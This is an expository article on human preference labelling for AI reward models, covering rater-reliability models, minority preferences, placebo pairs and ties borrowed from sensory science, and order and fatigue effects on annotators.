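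A dull rater can even be more informative than a sharp one, as noted in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier, anonymous version of *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* by Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026). A rater who always picks the better answer shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. A rater with a slope of 1 and noise of 1 picks the better answer 76% of the time when the answers differ by 1 and 92% when they differ by 2, so how often they make mistakes shows how close the answers are.

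### How much could modelling raters help?

Estimating raters' reliability has a sound theoretical basis. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when raters differ in precision, a model that accounts for those differences estimates the items' values with less error than one that treats the raters as equal. The proof assumes a large amount of data and a correct model of how people choose. The researchers intend the method for tasks where raters disagree because they differ in expertise rather than taste.

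The size of the benefit depends on how much raters differ. For pairs of similar quality, the efficiency of treating everyone alike is roughly

(average β)² / average of β²

If half the labels come from raters with a β of 1 and half from raters with a β of 0.5, the efficiency is 0.75² / 0.625 = 0.90, and the developer could make up for ignoring the difference by collecting 11% more labels. If half the labels are random guesses, the efficiency is 0.5, and the developer would need twice as many. A reliability model is therefore most useful when some raters are very bad.

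Shejole and colleagues' results on real raters are consistent with this. They developed BoRaEM, a faster way to fit the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, and compared it with other methods on two datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 people made about 250,000 choices about which of two faces was older. In Passage, 624 people made 11,763 choices about which of two texts was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the correct order.

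| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The best method improved on ordinary Bradley-Terry by 0.2 percentage points on FaceAge and by 2.0 on Passage. FaceAge already excluded workers who failed gold questions, which probably left little to correct.

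The large gains appeared only when the researchers added simulated spammers to FaceAge. Some picked at random, some always chose the same side and some gave reversed answers. As spammers rose to 44% of the workers, ordinary Bradley-Terry did much worse, while the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models with a reliability number held up best. In fully simulated data with no reversed raters, the reliability models did slightly worse when comparisons were few, since they had to estimate more numbers from the same data.

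Unlike preference labels, both real datasets have correct answers (people's ages and standard reading levels), so a worker who disagrees with the others may simply be wrong.

### Learning from labels and rating the raters together

Newer methods estimate reliability while training a language model. Two have used MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair. Its 227 annotators averaged about 184 labels each.

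Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use essentially the Crowd-BT model. For each label, their method combines the annotator's estimated reliability with the language model's own prediction to get the probability that the label is correct. Suppose an annotator is 80% reliable and picks an answer that the model gives only a 10% chance of being preferred. The probability that the label is correct is then

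(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Training now pushes the model more strongly away from this label than towards it. The method then sets the annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over their labels, and repeats. Annotators therefore get a high reliability rating when they agree with the model being trained on their labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could go wrong if the model starts out badly misaligned.

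*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability before training by comparing annotators with each other. Its method, RGPO, assumes that each pair of answers has a true label: the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. It estimates how likely each annotator is to give each label for each possible true label, which distinguishes an annotator who calls too many ties from one who guesses. It then drops the pairs it estimates to be tied and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

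Huang and colleagues say that this doesn't unfairly penalise annotators who get many ambiguous pairs. Their equations don't seem to support that, because they have no term for how close the two answers are. An annotator who happened to get the hardest pairs would disagree with others more often and receive a lower reliability score.

Both teams applied their methods to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares each answer with a reference model's and picks the better one. The table gives the win rates, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers.

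| Method | Language model | Ordinary DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

These are real annotators and the improvements are consistent, but it is doubtful how much of them comes from knowing who gave each label. Cao and colleagues also trained on data without annotator identities, treating all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator. Mistral's win rate rose by 7.0 percentage points on that data and 3.0 on MultiPref, while Llama's rose by 3.3 and 4.4 points respectively. A method that never distinguishes between raters can produce gains of this size by discounting labels to which the model assigns low probability. The researchers could have measured what identities add by training on MultiPref again with all 227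 annotators treated as one.

RGPO's results raise the same doubt. Huang and colleagues also used a version of HelpSteer2 that has several ratings for each answer but no annotator identities, and treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one annotator. Llama's win rate with DPO rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than the 2.7-point gain with MultiPref's real identities. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions captured real differences between annotators. But the benefit may also come from dropping pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs, presumably without many of the most contested ones. Dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence gave a gain of only 0.5 points.

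Some of the larger reported gains also depend on the baseline or the settings. With another training method, SimPO, RGPO raised Llama's unadjusted win rate on HelpSteer2 from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the same model had scored 31.6% before any of this training. Changing RE-PO's initial reliability setting from 0.9 to 0.99 cut its gain for Mistral from 7.0 points to 2.4.

None of these experiments shows that a reward model became better at predicting human preferences. A language model did the judging, and DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model to test. Cao and colleagues checked their reliability estimates directly and found that they closely followed the true values, but for this check they added artificial errors to a dataset and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. A more relevant test would be to hold back some of MultiPref's labels and see whether accounting for each rater's reliability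 helps a reward model predict them.

### What can be learned from one label per pair?

When each pair has only one label, a developer faces two separate problems: putting the answers on a common scale and comparing the raters.

The Bradley-Terry model can put items on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. If raters compare A with B and C with D, their choices don't show whether A is better than C. Preference data consist largely of such unconnected groups, because each prompt has its own answers. A reward model gets around this by calculating scores from the text, so what it learns about clear explanations from one pair also changes its scores for other answers.

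As with scores, comparing raters requires that they judge some of the same items. Suppose Ines labels pairs of computer programs and picks the one with the higher estimated quality 76% of the time, while Karl labels pairs of poems and does so 64% of the time. Karl may be half as reliable, or the poems may be half as far apart in quality. If both had judged the same pairs with these results, the quality differences would be the same, and the analyst could conclude that Karl's ratio of slope to noise is half that of Ines.

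*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons must connect all the items, and shared pairs must connect all the raters. Raters can be connected indirectly, as when Ines shares pairs with Karl and Karl shares others with Omar. The items in a shared pair must also differ in value, because even a perfect rater can only guess when two answers are equally good. Under these conditions, enough data will determine the items' values and the raters' reliabilities, except for the unit of measurement, an additive constant and the overall direction.

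An analyst can compare two raters who judged the same pair, and sometimes two who did not. If Ines compares A with B and B with C many times, the analyst can infer how she would choose between A and C and compare that with Karl's choices between them. This could work for InstructGPT, where contractors ranked several answers to one prompt, but not for isolated pairs.

When each pair gets only one label, a developer can instead assign pairs to raters at random. Each rater then gets equally difficult pairs on average, so a rater whose choices are harder to predict probably differs from the others. The developer still can't tell whether that rater is careless or has different taste. Hosseini and colleagues rely on the shared reward model to connect raters who never judge the same pair, and they say this helps training but doesn't guarantee correct estimates.

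The amount of data per rater matters too. At the error rates from the earlier calculation for anchors, it takes about 83 labels to distinguish a rater who picks the better answer 64% of the time from one who picks it 76% of the time. That assumes the analyst already knows which answer is better and all the pairs are equally difficult. Huang and colleagues found a group of annotators with reliability scores below 0.4, compared with an average of 0.65, and traced most of these scores to people who had labelled very few pairs. A developer can avoid overreacting to a few labels by starting each rater's score near the average. If a rater matches the consensus on one of five pairs, their raw score is 20%. Adding 20 imaginary labels with 65% agreement raises it to 56%, and the imaginary labels matter less as real ones accumulate.

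### How a minority taste becomes "low reliability"

All models with a single reliability number assume that raters perceive the same underlying values. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states this assumption and leaves differing values to other work. *Relatively Rational*, which estimates values and reliabilities together, also requires shared values. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but their method still measures every annotator against that preference.

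Suppose ten raters are perfectly consistent. In half of the pairs, one answer is more accurate, and all ten pick it. In the other half, the answers differ only in length, and seven raters always pick the shorter one while three always pick the longer one. The three agree with the majority on every accuracy pair and no length pair, or 50% of the time overall. Crowd-BT therefore gives them a reliability of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and their labels no longer affect the result.

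Removing the three dissenters also changes what the reward model learns about length. When all ten votes count, 70% favour the shorter answer, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. Without the dissenters, the vote is unanimous and training can keep increasing the difference, so a moderate majority preference becomes an extreme one. The developer also loses three people's good judgements of accuracy.

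Hosseini and colleagues saw something similar in simulations. Their method, designed for training robots and similar systems, can give raters negative trust and reverse their labels. It did this successfully for raters who reversed every judgement, but gave those who reversed only some, at random, a trust close to zero or slightly positive. A rater who opposes the majority only on questions of length would probably get the same treatment, since a single number can't record which judgements they reversed.

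The method also depends on who is in the majority. Multiplying all the values and all the trust numbers by −1 gives the same choices, so the labels can't show which direction is right. Hosseini and colleagues start by trusting everyone equally, which lets the larger group decide. In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed, and the wrong direction in all 200 with one reliable rater and three reversed. In real preference data, the "reversed" raters may be people who sincerely want something else, and the method would correct their labels as mistakes.

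Another approach is to estimate separate values for each group. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when this is possible for two groups of users when we don't know who made which choice. A single pair of items isn't enough, because inconsistent raters and divided tastes can produce the same percentage. Four items form six pairs, which give six percentages to estimate seven unknowns: three differences in value for each group and the groups' relative size. Five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns, so estimation may become possible, though *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* notes that it can still fail for exceptional sets of values.

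Annotator identities make rater bias much easier to detect, because they can show, for example, that the same three people keep choosing the longer answer. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses identities to estimate reliability and can also find minority groups among the annotators. But in its experiments every user judged every pair, which would be far too expensive for most preference datasets.

A developer can get much of this information from a small set of pairs that all raters judge twice. Raters who toss a coin repeat their own choices half the time and agree with each other half the time. The three raters who like long answers would always do both, even though all six people have the same estimated reliability.

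## What do pairs of identical samples reveal about forced preferences?

When annotators must choose between two equally good answers, the resulting label looks just like one that records a real preference. To measure how often people invent preferences, sensory scientists give them a placebo pair, which is two identical samples presented as if they might differ. Anyone who prefers one of them is reacting to something other than the recipe.

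### Preferences between identical foods

In an early test in 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed pairs of cigarettes from the same production run to 1,787 consumers. About 40% preferred one cigarette, 40% preferred the other, and only 20% reported no preference.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave pairs of identical samples to more than 2,000 people. With potato chips, about 30% chose "no preference", wherever that option appeared on the answer sheet. The share rose to as much as 60% when the sheet had two or three versions of "no preference". People who ticked a box at random would choose "no preference" 33% of the time if it was one box of three, and 60% if it was three boxes of five. The share may therefore have risen only because there were more "no preference" boxes to tick.

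Random ticking can't fully explain the results, because they differ between countries. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave pairs of identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese only 9%. Jeon and colleagues also found that Koreans chose it less often than Americans. When the sheet had two "no preference" options, however, the difference was significant only for Koreans who answered anonymously. This would be surprising if people state preferences to please the researcher, since anonymity should reduce that pressure.

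Changing the question reduces false preferences a little. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most consumers stated false preferences about identical chips, orange juices and cookies. Slightly fewer did so when they rated how much they liked each sample and the researchers inferred their preference from the two ratings. A six-point scale about liking and buying produced the fewest false preferences, which the researchers attribute to its small number of categories. On a coarse scale, two slightly different impressions are more likely to get the same rating.

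Some preferences between supposedly identical samples may be real, because two chips from one bag can differ in salt or crispness. People choose "no preference" more often if they taste the placebo pair (the identical samples) after the pair being studied. *Paired preference tests and placebo placement* (2020) found that this effect was weaker for foods that vary more from sample to sample, and attributed the difference to that variation.

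### A threshold for "no preference"

Sensory statisticians call a paired choice with a "no preference" option the 2-AC (2-alternative choice) protocol. Its Thurstonian model adds a threshold, τ, to the model for forced choices. The taster picks the stronger impression only if the two differ by more than τ, and otherwise answers "no preference". If each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and sample A is better by d, then

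P(prefers A) = Φ((d − τ) / √2)

P(prefers B) = Φ((−d − τ) / √2)

and the remaining answers are "no preference". Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), in *R-companion to Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, show how to calculate d and τ from the three percentages.

Suppose identical samples split 35/30/35, with "no preference" in the middle. Here d is 0, so Φ(−τ / √2) must equal 0.35. The point with 35% of a normal distribution below it is −0.385, so τ is 0.385 × √2, or about 0.545. With that threshold, the model predicts these results for samples that do differ:

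| True difference | Prefers A | No preference | Prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 18% | 7% |

A difference of 0.5 hardly changes the share of "no preference", but it makes A more than twice as popular as B. A company that compared the votes for A and B would need about 82 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level. If it checked only whether "no preference" had fallen below 30%, it would need about 5,450. A high share of "no preference" is therefore weak evidence that two products are equally good.

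### What a baseline adds

The expected split for identical samples in a product category is called the identicality norm. Comparing results with this norm can reveal disagreement even when A and B get equal votes. Suppose half the consumers prefer A by 1.5 and the other half prefer B by 1.5. Averaging the table's last row with its mirror image gives 41% for A, 18% for "no preference" and 41% for B. The 18% is well below the norm of 30%, which suggests that the consumers are divided rather than indifferent.

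The 2-AC model can't detect this from the test pair alone, because it fits 41/18/41 perfectly with no difference between the products and a threshold of 0.32. Only the placebo pair shows that these consumers' threshold is 0.545. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, therefore estimate the threshold and the difference from test and placebo pairs together.

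If consumers judge the same products several times, the model can also estimate how much preferences vary between consumers. In a yoghurt example from Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, an average consumer would choose yoghurt A about 69% of the time when A was the reference sample. But the 5% of consumers who leaned most towards yoghurt B would choose B at least 86% of the time.

The norm has to come from similar people answering the same question. Hasegawa and colleagues' percentages imply a threshold of about 0.43 for the Americans and 0.16 for the Japanese. A company that applied the American norm in Japan could conclude that consumers were sharply divided over two identical juices.

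The norm also has to come from enough people. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) found that an earlier test based on the norm produced too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample. This is because an estimated norm has its own error. If 100 people taste the placebo pair, another 100 taste the test pair, and the analyst treats the placebo result as exact, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate will have a rate of about 22%. With 1,000 people in the placebo group, the rate is about 7%.

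### Should a company remove people who fail?

A second use of placebo pairs, described in *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011), is to exclude consumers who state a preference between identical samples. A drawback is that this screening often leaves only 20–35% of the original sample, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014).

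The people who remain after screening may not be any better at the task. If everyone has a threshold of 0.545, each person has a 30% chance of answering "no preference" to a placebo pair, so those who do are a random selection. They would still split 49/28/23 on the test pair, and the company would have discarded 70% of its data without any benefit. Screening works only if some people are consistently more cautious than others.

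A second placebo pair would help to show whether everyone has the same 30% chance of choosing "no preference" or 30% of people always choose it and the rest never do. In the first case, 9% of people would choose it both times, compared with 30% in the second.

In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues provide some evidence against judging individuals by a single test. They gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks in three types of preference test, all of which included identical samples. Even people who were consistent within one type of test were inconsistent across types. The researchers recommend combining many people's results when products differ only slightly.

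Another screening method gives people three samples, two of them identical, and removes anyone who prefers one of the identical two. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) tested this method with 256 consumers and orange juices that were hard to tell apart. People tended to mark down the odd sample because it was different. Someone could therefore pass the screening and still state a false preference, so the researchers reject the method unless the test is repeated.

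With better instructions, researchers may be able to keep more of the sample. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to state a preference, and kept 80–90% of their consumers. This suggests that many false preferences come from how people understand the task.

The same instructions could also suppress weak but real preferences. If 85% of people answer "no preference" to a placebo pair, the threshold is about 2.04. With a true difference of 0.5, 14% would then choose the better sample, 82% would report no preference, and 4% would choose the other sample. The few remaining preferences are more one-sided, which limits the loss of sensitivity. Detecting the difference would take roughly 120 people instead of 82.

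Another approach keeps all participants but discounts preferences that aren't repeated in a second test. In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications*, 208 consumers compared fermented milk products with a reference sample. People tend to prefer whichever product seems to match the reference. A balanced design uses each product in turn as the reference, so people with no real preference will tend to change their choice, while those with a real preference should choose the same product both times.

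### What happens to ties in preference data?

ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* allows both forced choice and a "no preference" option. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few human preference datasets used in AI let people express indifference, because indifference seems to provide no useful information about the two answers.

Some projects allow ties. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous language models, has offered four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The instructions for *Aya Model* (2024) let annotators choose "both good" or "both bad", but told them to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". This instruction probably lowers the threshold, and it is the opposite of what Xia and colleagues did.

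Analysts must then decide how to handle ties. Lee (2026) discards them in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* because they don't favour either model, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also left them out of its tests. Food companies face the same problem when they advertise that consumers prefer their product. Castura (2018) explains in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* that the guides for such claims have redistributed the "no preference" votes so that only two categories remain.

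These choices affect what a reward model learns. The next table uses the same true difference (0.5) and threshold (0.545), and converts each result into a difference in Bradley-Terry scores.

| Treatment of ties | Share for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| discard them | 68% | 0.75 |
| split them evenly | 63% | 0.53 |
| force everyone to choose | 64% | 0.57 |

Discarding ties makes the gap about a third larger than forced choice would. With the cautious instructions that gave the 14/82/4 split, A's share would be 79% and the score difference 1.34. Two groups of annotators could therefore perceive the same difference between two answers, but the reward model would learn a much larger difference from the group that called more ties.

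Forced choice can teach a reward model preferences that annotators don't have. If most annotators with no preference between two answers pick the longer one, the model learns to favour length.

A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the ties and giving the model a threshold. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967 and 1970. The 1967 version works like the 2-AC model, but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) mentions later work that applied these extensions to language models and found that ignoring ties made learning less effective.

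*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses a simpler threshold to compare automatic scores with human judgements. It counts two close scores as a tie, and sets the cut-off so that the scores produce as many ties as the human raters did. If the instructions made raters reluctant to call ties, this method will also produce fewer ties.

A tie can reflect an annotator's indecision rather than equally good answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* models indecision as a conflict between priorities. For example, an annotator may find one answer more accurate and the other much clearer, and be unable to decide which matters more. A developer who treats this as indifference loses the information that the answers differ in accuracy and clarity.

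Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, also doubt that ties show equality. In three datasets from Chatbot Arena, 30–40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely for questions rated very easy and 35% more likely for highly objective ones, where both models may give the same correct answer. The difference between the models' overall ratings hardly mattered, since even among the 10% of comparisons with the largest differences, ties were only 4–11% less likely.

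The 2-AC model can explain this. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.5 reduces ties from 30% to 28%, making them about 6% less likely. The tie rate can therefore stay nearly constant even if people call ties when answers seem close to them. Lee, however, found that ties were concentrated among closely matched models. The results may differ partly because Lee measured closeness by how evenly people voted between the two models being compared, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings.

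### Can a text have a placebo?

People can invent reasons for preferring one text to another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

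This doesn't show that 91% of the choices were meaningless. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the switches. The pairs may also have been unusually close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds.

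A true placebo pair is harder to make with text because readers can see that two texts are identical. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* had eight annotators rate the similarity of paired answers, including two pairs each in which both answers were the same. They gave these identical pairs the maximum rating in 46 of 48 judgements and 4 out of 5 in the other two. Annotators who recognise identical answers this reliably would presumably call them a tie if that option were available.

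Identical texts are therefore a good test of attention but can't measure the threshold for "no preference". Someone who clicks at random on "A", "B" or "tie" has an 11% chance of answering "tie" to both of two identical-text pairs. Screening makes more sense here than with food, because nearly every careful reader will pass. If the task doesn't allow ties, neither answer is wrong, but identical texts can still show whether an annotator habitually picks the same side.

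To measure the threshold, a developer needs texts that differ visibly but are about equally good, such as an answer and a paraphrase with the same content. Annotators may reasonably prefer one wording, however, so a preference between paraphrases isn't necessarily false. Repeating the pair later would help to distinguish real preferences from false ones, since an annotator who really prefers one wording should usually choose it again.

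Another option is to use two answers that the same model generated for the same prompt. Like two chips from one bag, neither is better on average, but one may be better in a particular pair. If the differences in quality within such pairs have a standard deviation of 1, annotators with a threshold of 0.545 will call a tie 25% of the time, instead of the 30% expected for identical answers. A developer who treated the answers as identical would therefore underestimate the threshold.

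For comparing two models, though, 25% is the more useful baseline, because each model's answers also vary. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows how much this variation can matter. Raters compared five different pairs of summaries from two models for each of 100 news articles, and could choose "no preference". They picked the same model only 46% of the time. Since each pair contained new summaries, some raters may have switched because the other model's summary was better.

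Ghosh and colleagues also propose a way to find prompts on which two models are hard to tell apart. They generate five answers from each model and measure how similar the answers are within each model and between the models. They then subtract the between-model similarity from the higher of the two within-model similarities. A result near zero means the two sets of answers are hard to distinguish, and people's preferences were less consistent on such prompts. These prompts would be good places to look for near-placebos, but low scores can also occur when both models' answers vary widely, so a developer would still have to check that the two answers in a pair were about equally good.

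No published study seems to have measured an identicality norm for preference annotators. If about 30% of judgements on same-model pairs were ties, a developer would need only around 320 judgements to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, or eight from each member of a team of 40. The developer would have to measure the rate again after any change to the instructions about ties.

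## Do fatigue and order effects in tasting carry over to reading?

Two identical lemonades can taste different because one followed a much sweeter drink, or because it was the taster's fifteenth sample of the day. Panel leaders guard against this by limiting the number of samples, scheduling rests, providing water and balancing serving orders. Some of these precautions only protect the tongue, but others address lapses of judgement or attention, which annotators can have too.

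### Why later samples taste different

Adaptation is a loss of sensitivity during continued exposure. Sugar water held in the mouth gradually tastes less sweet, and a mildly sweet lemonade straight afterwards may seem barely sweet. Carry-over means that part of the previous sample is still in the mouth. The burn of chilli and the dryness that red wine leaves on the tongue outlast the mouthful and can build up over a session. Contrast arises in the taster's judgement and makes a moderately sweet lemonade seem sweeter after an unsweetened one. Loss of attention depends on how long the taster has been working, regardless of what they tasted.

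| Cause | Effect of a very sweet lemonade on the next score for sweetness | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| adaptation | lowers it | rinsing and waiting |
| carry-over | raises it, because sugar remains in the mouth | rinsing and waiting |
| contrast | lowers it | balancing the order |
| loss of attention | no particular direction | breaks and shorter sessions |

Adaptation and contrast shift the score in the same direction, so a panel leader has to vary the time between samples to tell them apart. If the effect disappears after a glass of water and ten minutes' rest, adaptation is the more likely explanation.

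The causes are hard to separate in practice. In the odour study described earlier, for example, the slight loss of discrimination at the end could have come from olfactory fatigue or mental fatigue.

The right limit on samples depends on the product. The International Olive Council allows 12 oils a day, while the judges in Hodgson's wine study tasted 30 wines in a sitting. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* adds that some home and personal care products tire the senses excessively.

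### Balancing the serving order

Rests and limits reduce adaptation, carry-over and loss of attention. Palate cleansers such as water or plain crackers remove traces of the last sample. Panel leaders may also serve a warm-up sample and discard its score, because tasters have nothing to compare the first sample with and often give it an unusual score.

None of this removes contrast, since every later sample still follows another one. What a panel leader can do is spread the effect evenly across products. The usual tool is a Williams Latin square, which the statistician E. J. Williams published in 1949. For four lemonades, A to D, it looks like this:

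| Taster | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | D | C |
| Jan | B | C | A | D |
| Tom | C | D | B | A |
| Ruth | D | A | C | B |

Each lemonade appears once in every position, so the tasters' fatigue doesn't favour any of them. Each lemonade also comes directly after each of the others once. A simpler square, with the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, balances the positions but not the neighbours, because A follows D three times and never follows B or C.

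Suppose D is so sweet that the next sample scores one point lower. In the simpler square, A loses 0.75 points on average, while B and C lose nothing. In the Williams square, A, B and C each lose 0.25, so comparisons among them are fair. D still scores 0.25 points too high relative to the others, because it never follows itself.

The square doesn't balance effects that last longer than one sample. For example, A never comes two places before C. An odd number of samples also requires twice as many orders, so a panel needs ten orders for five lemonades.

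### What could have the same effect on a reader?

Physical adaptation and carry-over have no counterpart in reading, because an answer doesn't numb a sense organ or leave a residue on the tongue. But readers remember what they learned from the first answer, and they have no equivalent of a taster's rinse to make them forget it. If the first answer gives the correct date of a battle, the reader will notice the wrong date in the second. Someone who reads the answers in the opposite order may miss the mistake at first.

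The previous task can also change what a rater looks for. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* says some experts worry that scoresheets listing possible faults make beer judges go looking for them. An annotator who has just caught an invented quotation may check the next pair for accuracy more strictly than usual.

Contrast and loss of attention should affect readers as much as tasters. But contrast with an earlier pair matters less when the rater is choosing between two answers. If a brilliant pair lowers the rater's opinion of both answers in the next pair, the change cancels out, just as severity does. It could still affect whether the rater calls an answer "good" or "bad" when rating it alone.

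### Does it matter which answer comes first?

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked 94 people to judge AI answers, either as text or as speech. Each person read or heard 20 pairs of answers, one answer after the other, scored both out of 100 and then picked a winner or called a tie. The second answer scored an estimated 2.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 4.7. The effect didn't differ clearly between text and speech.

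An effect of that size would rarely change the winner, because readers' two scores differed by 41.7 points on average when they picked a winner, compared with 3.3 when they called a tie.

The researchers also suggest that order effects explain why people's choices agreed barely better than chance (an alpha of .03 for text). The low alpha doesn't support this, because it would be close to zero even without an order effect. The researchers recorded choices as "first" or "second", and different people saw the answers in different orders, so two people who preferred the same answer often counted as disagreeing.

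de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found no position bias when 300 annotators compared 1,000 pairs side by side, with three annotators per pair. The result of their test corresponds to a split of about 50.5 to 49.5, and leaves room for a bias of up to about two percentage points. This may not conflict with the other experiment, because a small advantage in scores would tip only the closest choices. The layout may also help, since annotators who see both answers at once can easily go back and forth. They re-read something in 54% of comparisons.

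The software blurred the text until annotators moved the mouse over it, so their mouse movements showed what they had read. They often skipped words near the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. Perhaps they stopped reading because they had already decided against that answer, or rejected it because they hadn't read its best part, which came last. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts.

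*PARIKSHA* (2024), an ordinary annotation project for multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. On average, over 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. At most about one verdict in ten therefore depended on the answers' position, and some of the changes were probably the raters' usual inconsistency.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" judgements, as we would expect if position mainly affects close decisions. But the researchers acknowledge that better language models may have written more of the second answers. Wang and colleagues report a low position bias for HelpSteer3-Preference, with the same possible explanation.

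A developer could rule out that explanation by randomising the positions, which would also protect the reward model. Suppose the second position really does win 41.6 to 36.5, and the developer always puts the new model's answer second. Two equally good models would then appear to differ by 0.13 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If each model's answers appear second in half the comparisons, the advantage cancels out.

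### Does the previous item matter?

The most detailed evidence on sequence effects comes from older annotation tasks that don't involve preferences. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's previous label helped predict the next one after accounting for the experts' answer.

In one task, workers read two sentences and chose which event happened first. They tended to alternate between labels, once the researchers had excluded people who gave the same label every time. The estimated effect implies that a worker otherwise equally likely to give either label would repeat the previous one about 44% of the time. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the figure would be about 48%. Workers may have felt that a "false" was due after a "true", as gamblers do at roulette.

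The event task resembles preference labelling because the worker reads two texts and picks one. An annotator who has just chosen the left-hand answer three times may start to favour the right. Unlike a general change in standards, this bias doesn't cancel out when the two answers are compared.

When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect went the other way. A translation that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than a translation that followed a good one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order. If each worker had seen a different random order, the errors would have been independent, and averaging would have reduced them much more.

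Among good workers, the link with the previous score also weakened over each set of 100 items, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think workers needed time to settle on how to use the scale. Fatigue would more likely have strengthened the link as the set went on.

They found no significant effect among good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines, possibly because workers rated six other emotional qualities before returning to the same one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, however, reported a contrast effect, giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts. This is one person's impression, but it shows that a rater can be aware of the effect and still be influenced by it.

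### Do annotators get worse as they go on?

According to Broukhim and colleagues, nobody had previously studied time on task in preference annotation. In their experiment, average scores showed no significant trend over the 20 pairs, even though readers spent an estimated 40% less time or more on the last pair than on the first. The researchers conclude that readers became more efficient without making less effort, and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

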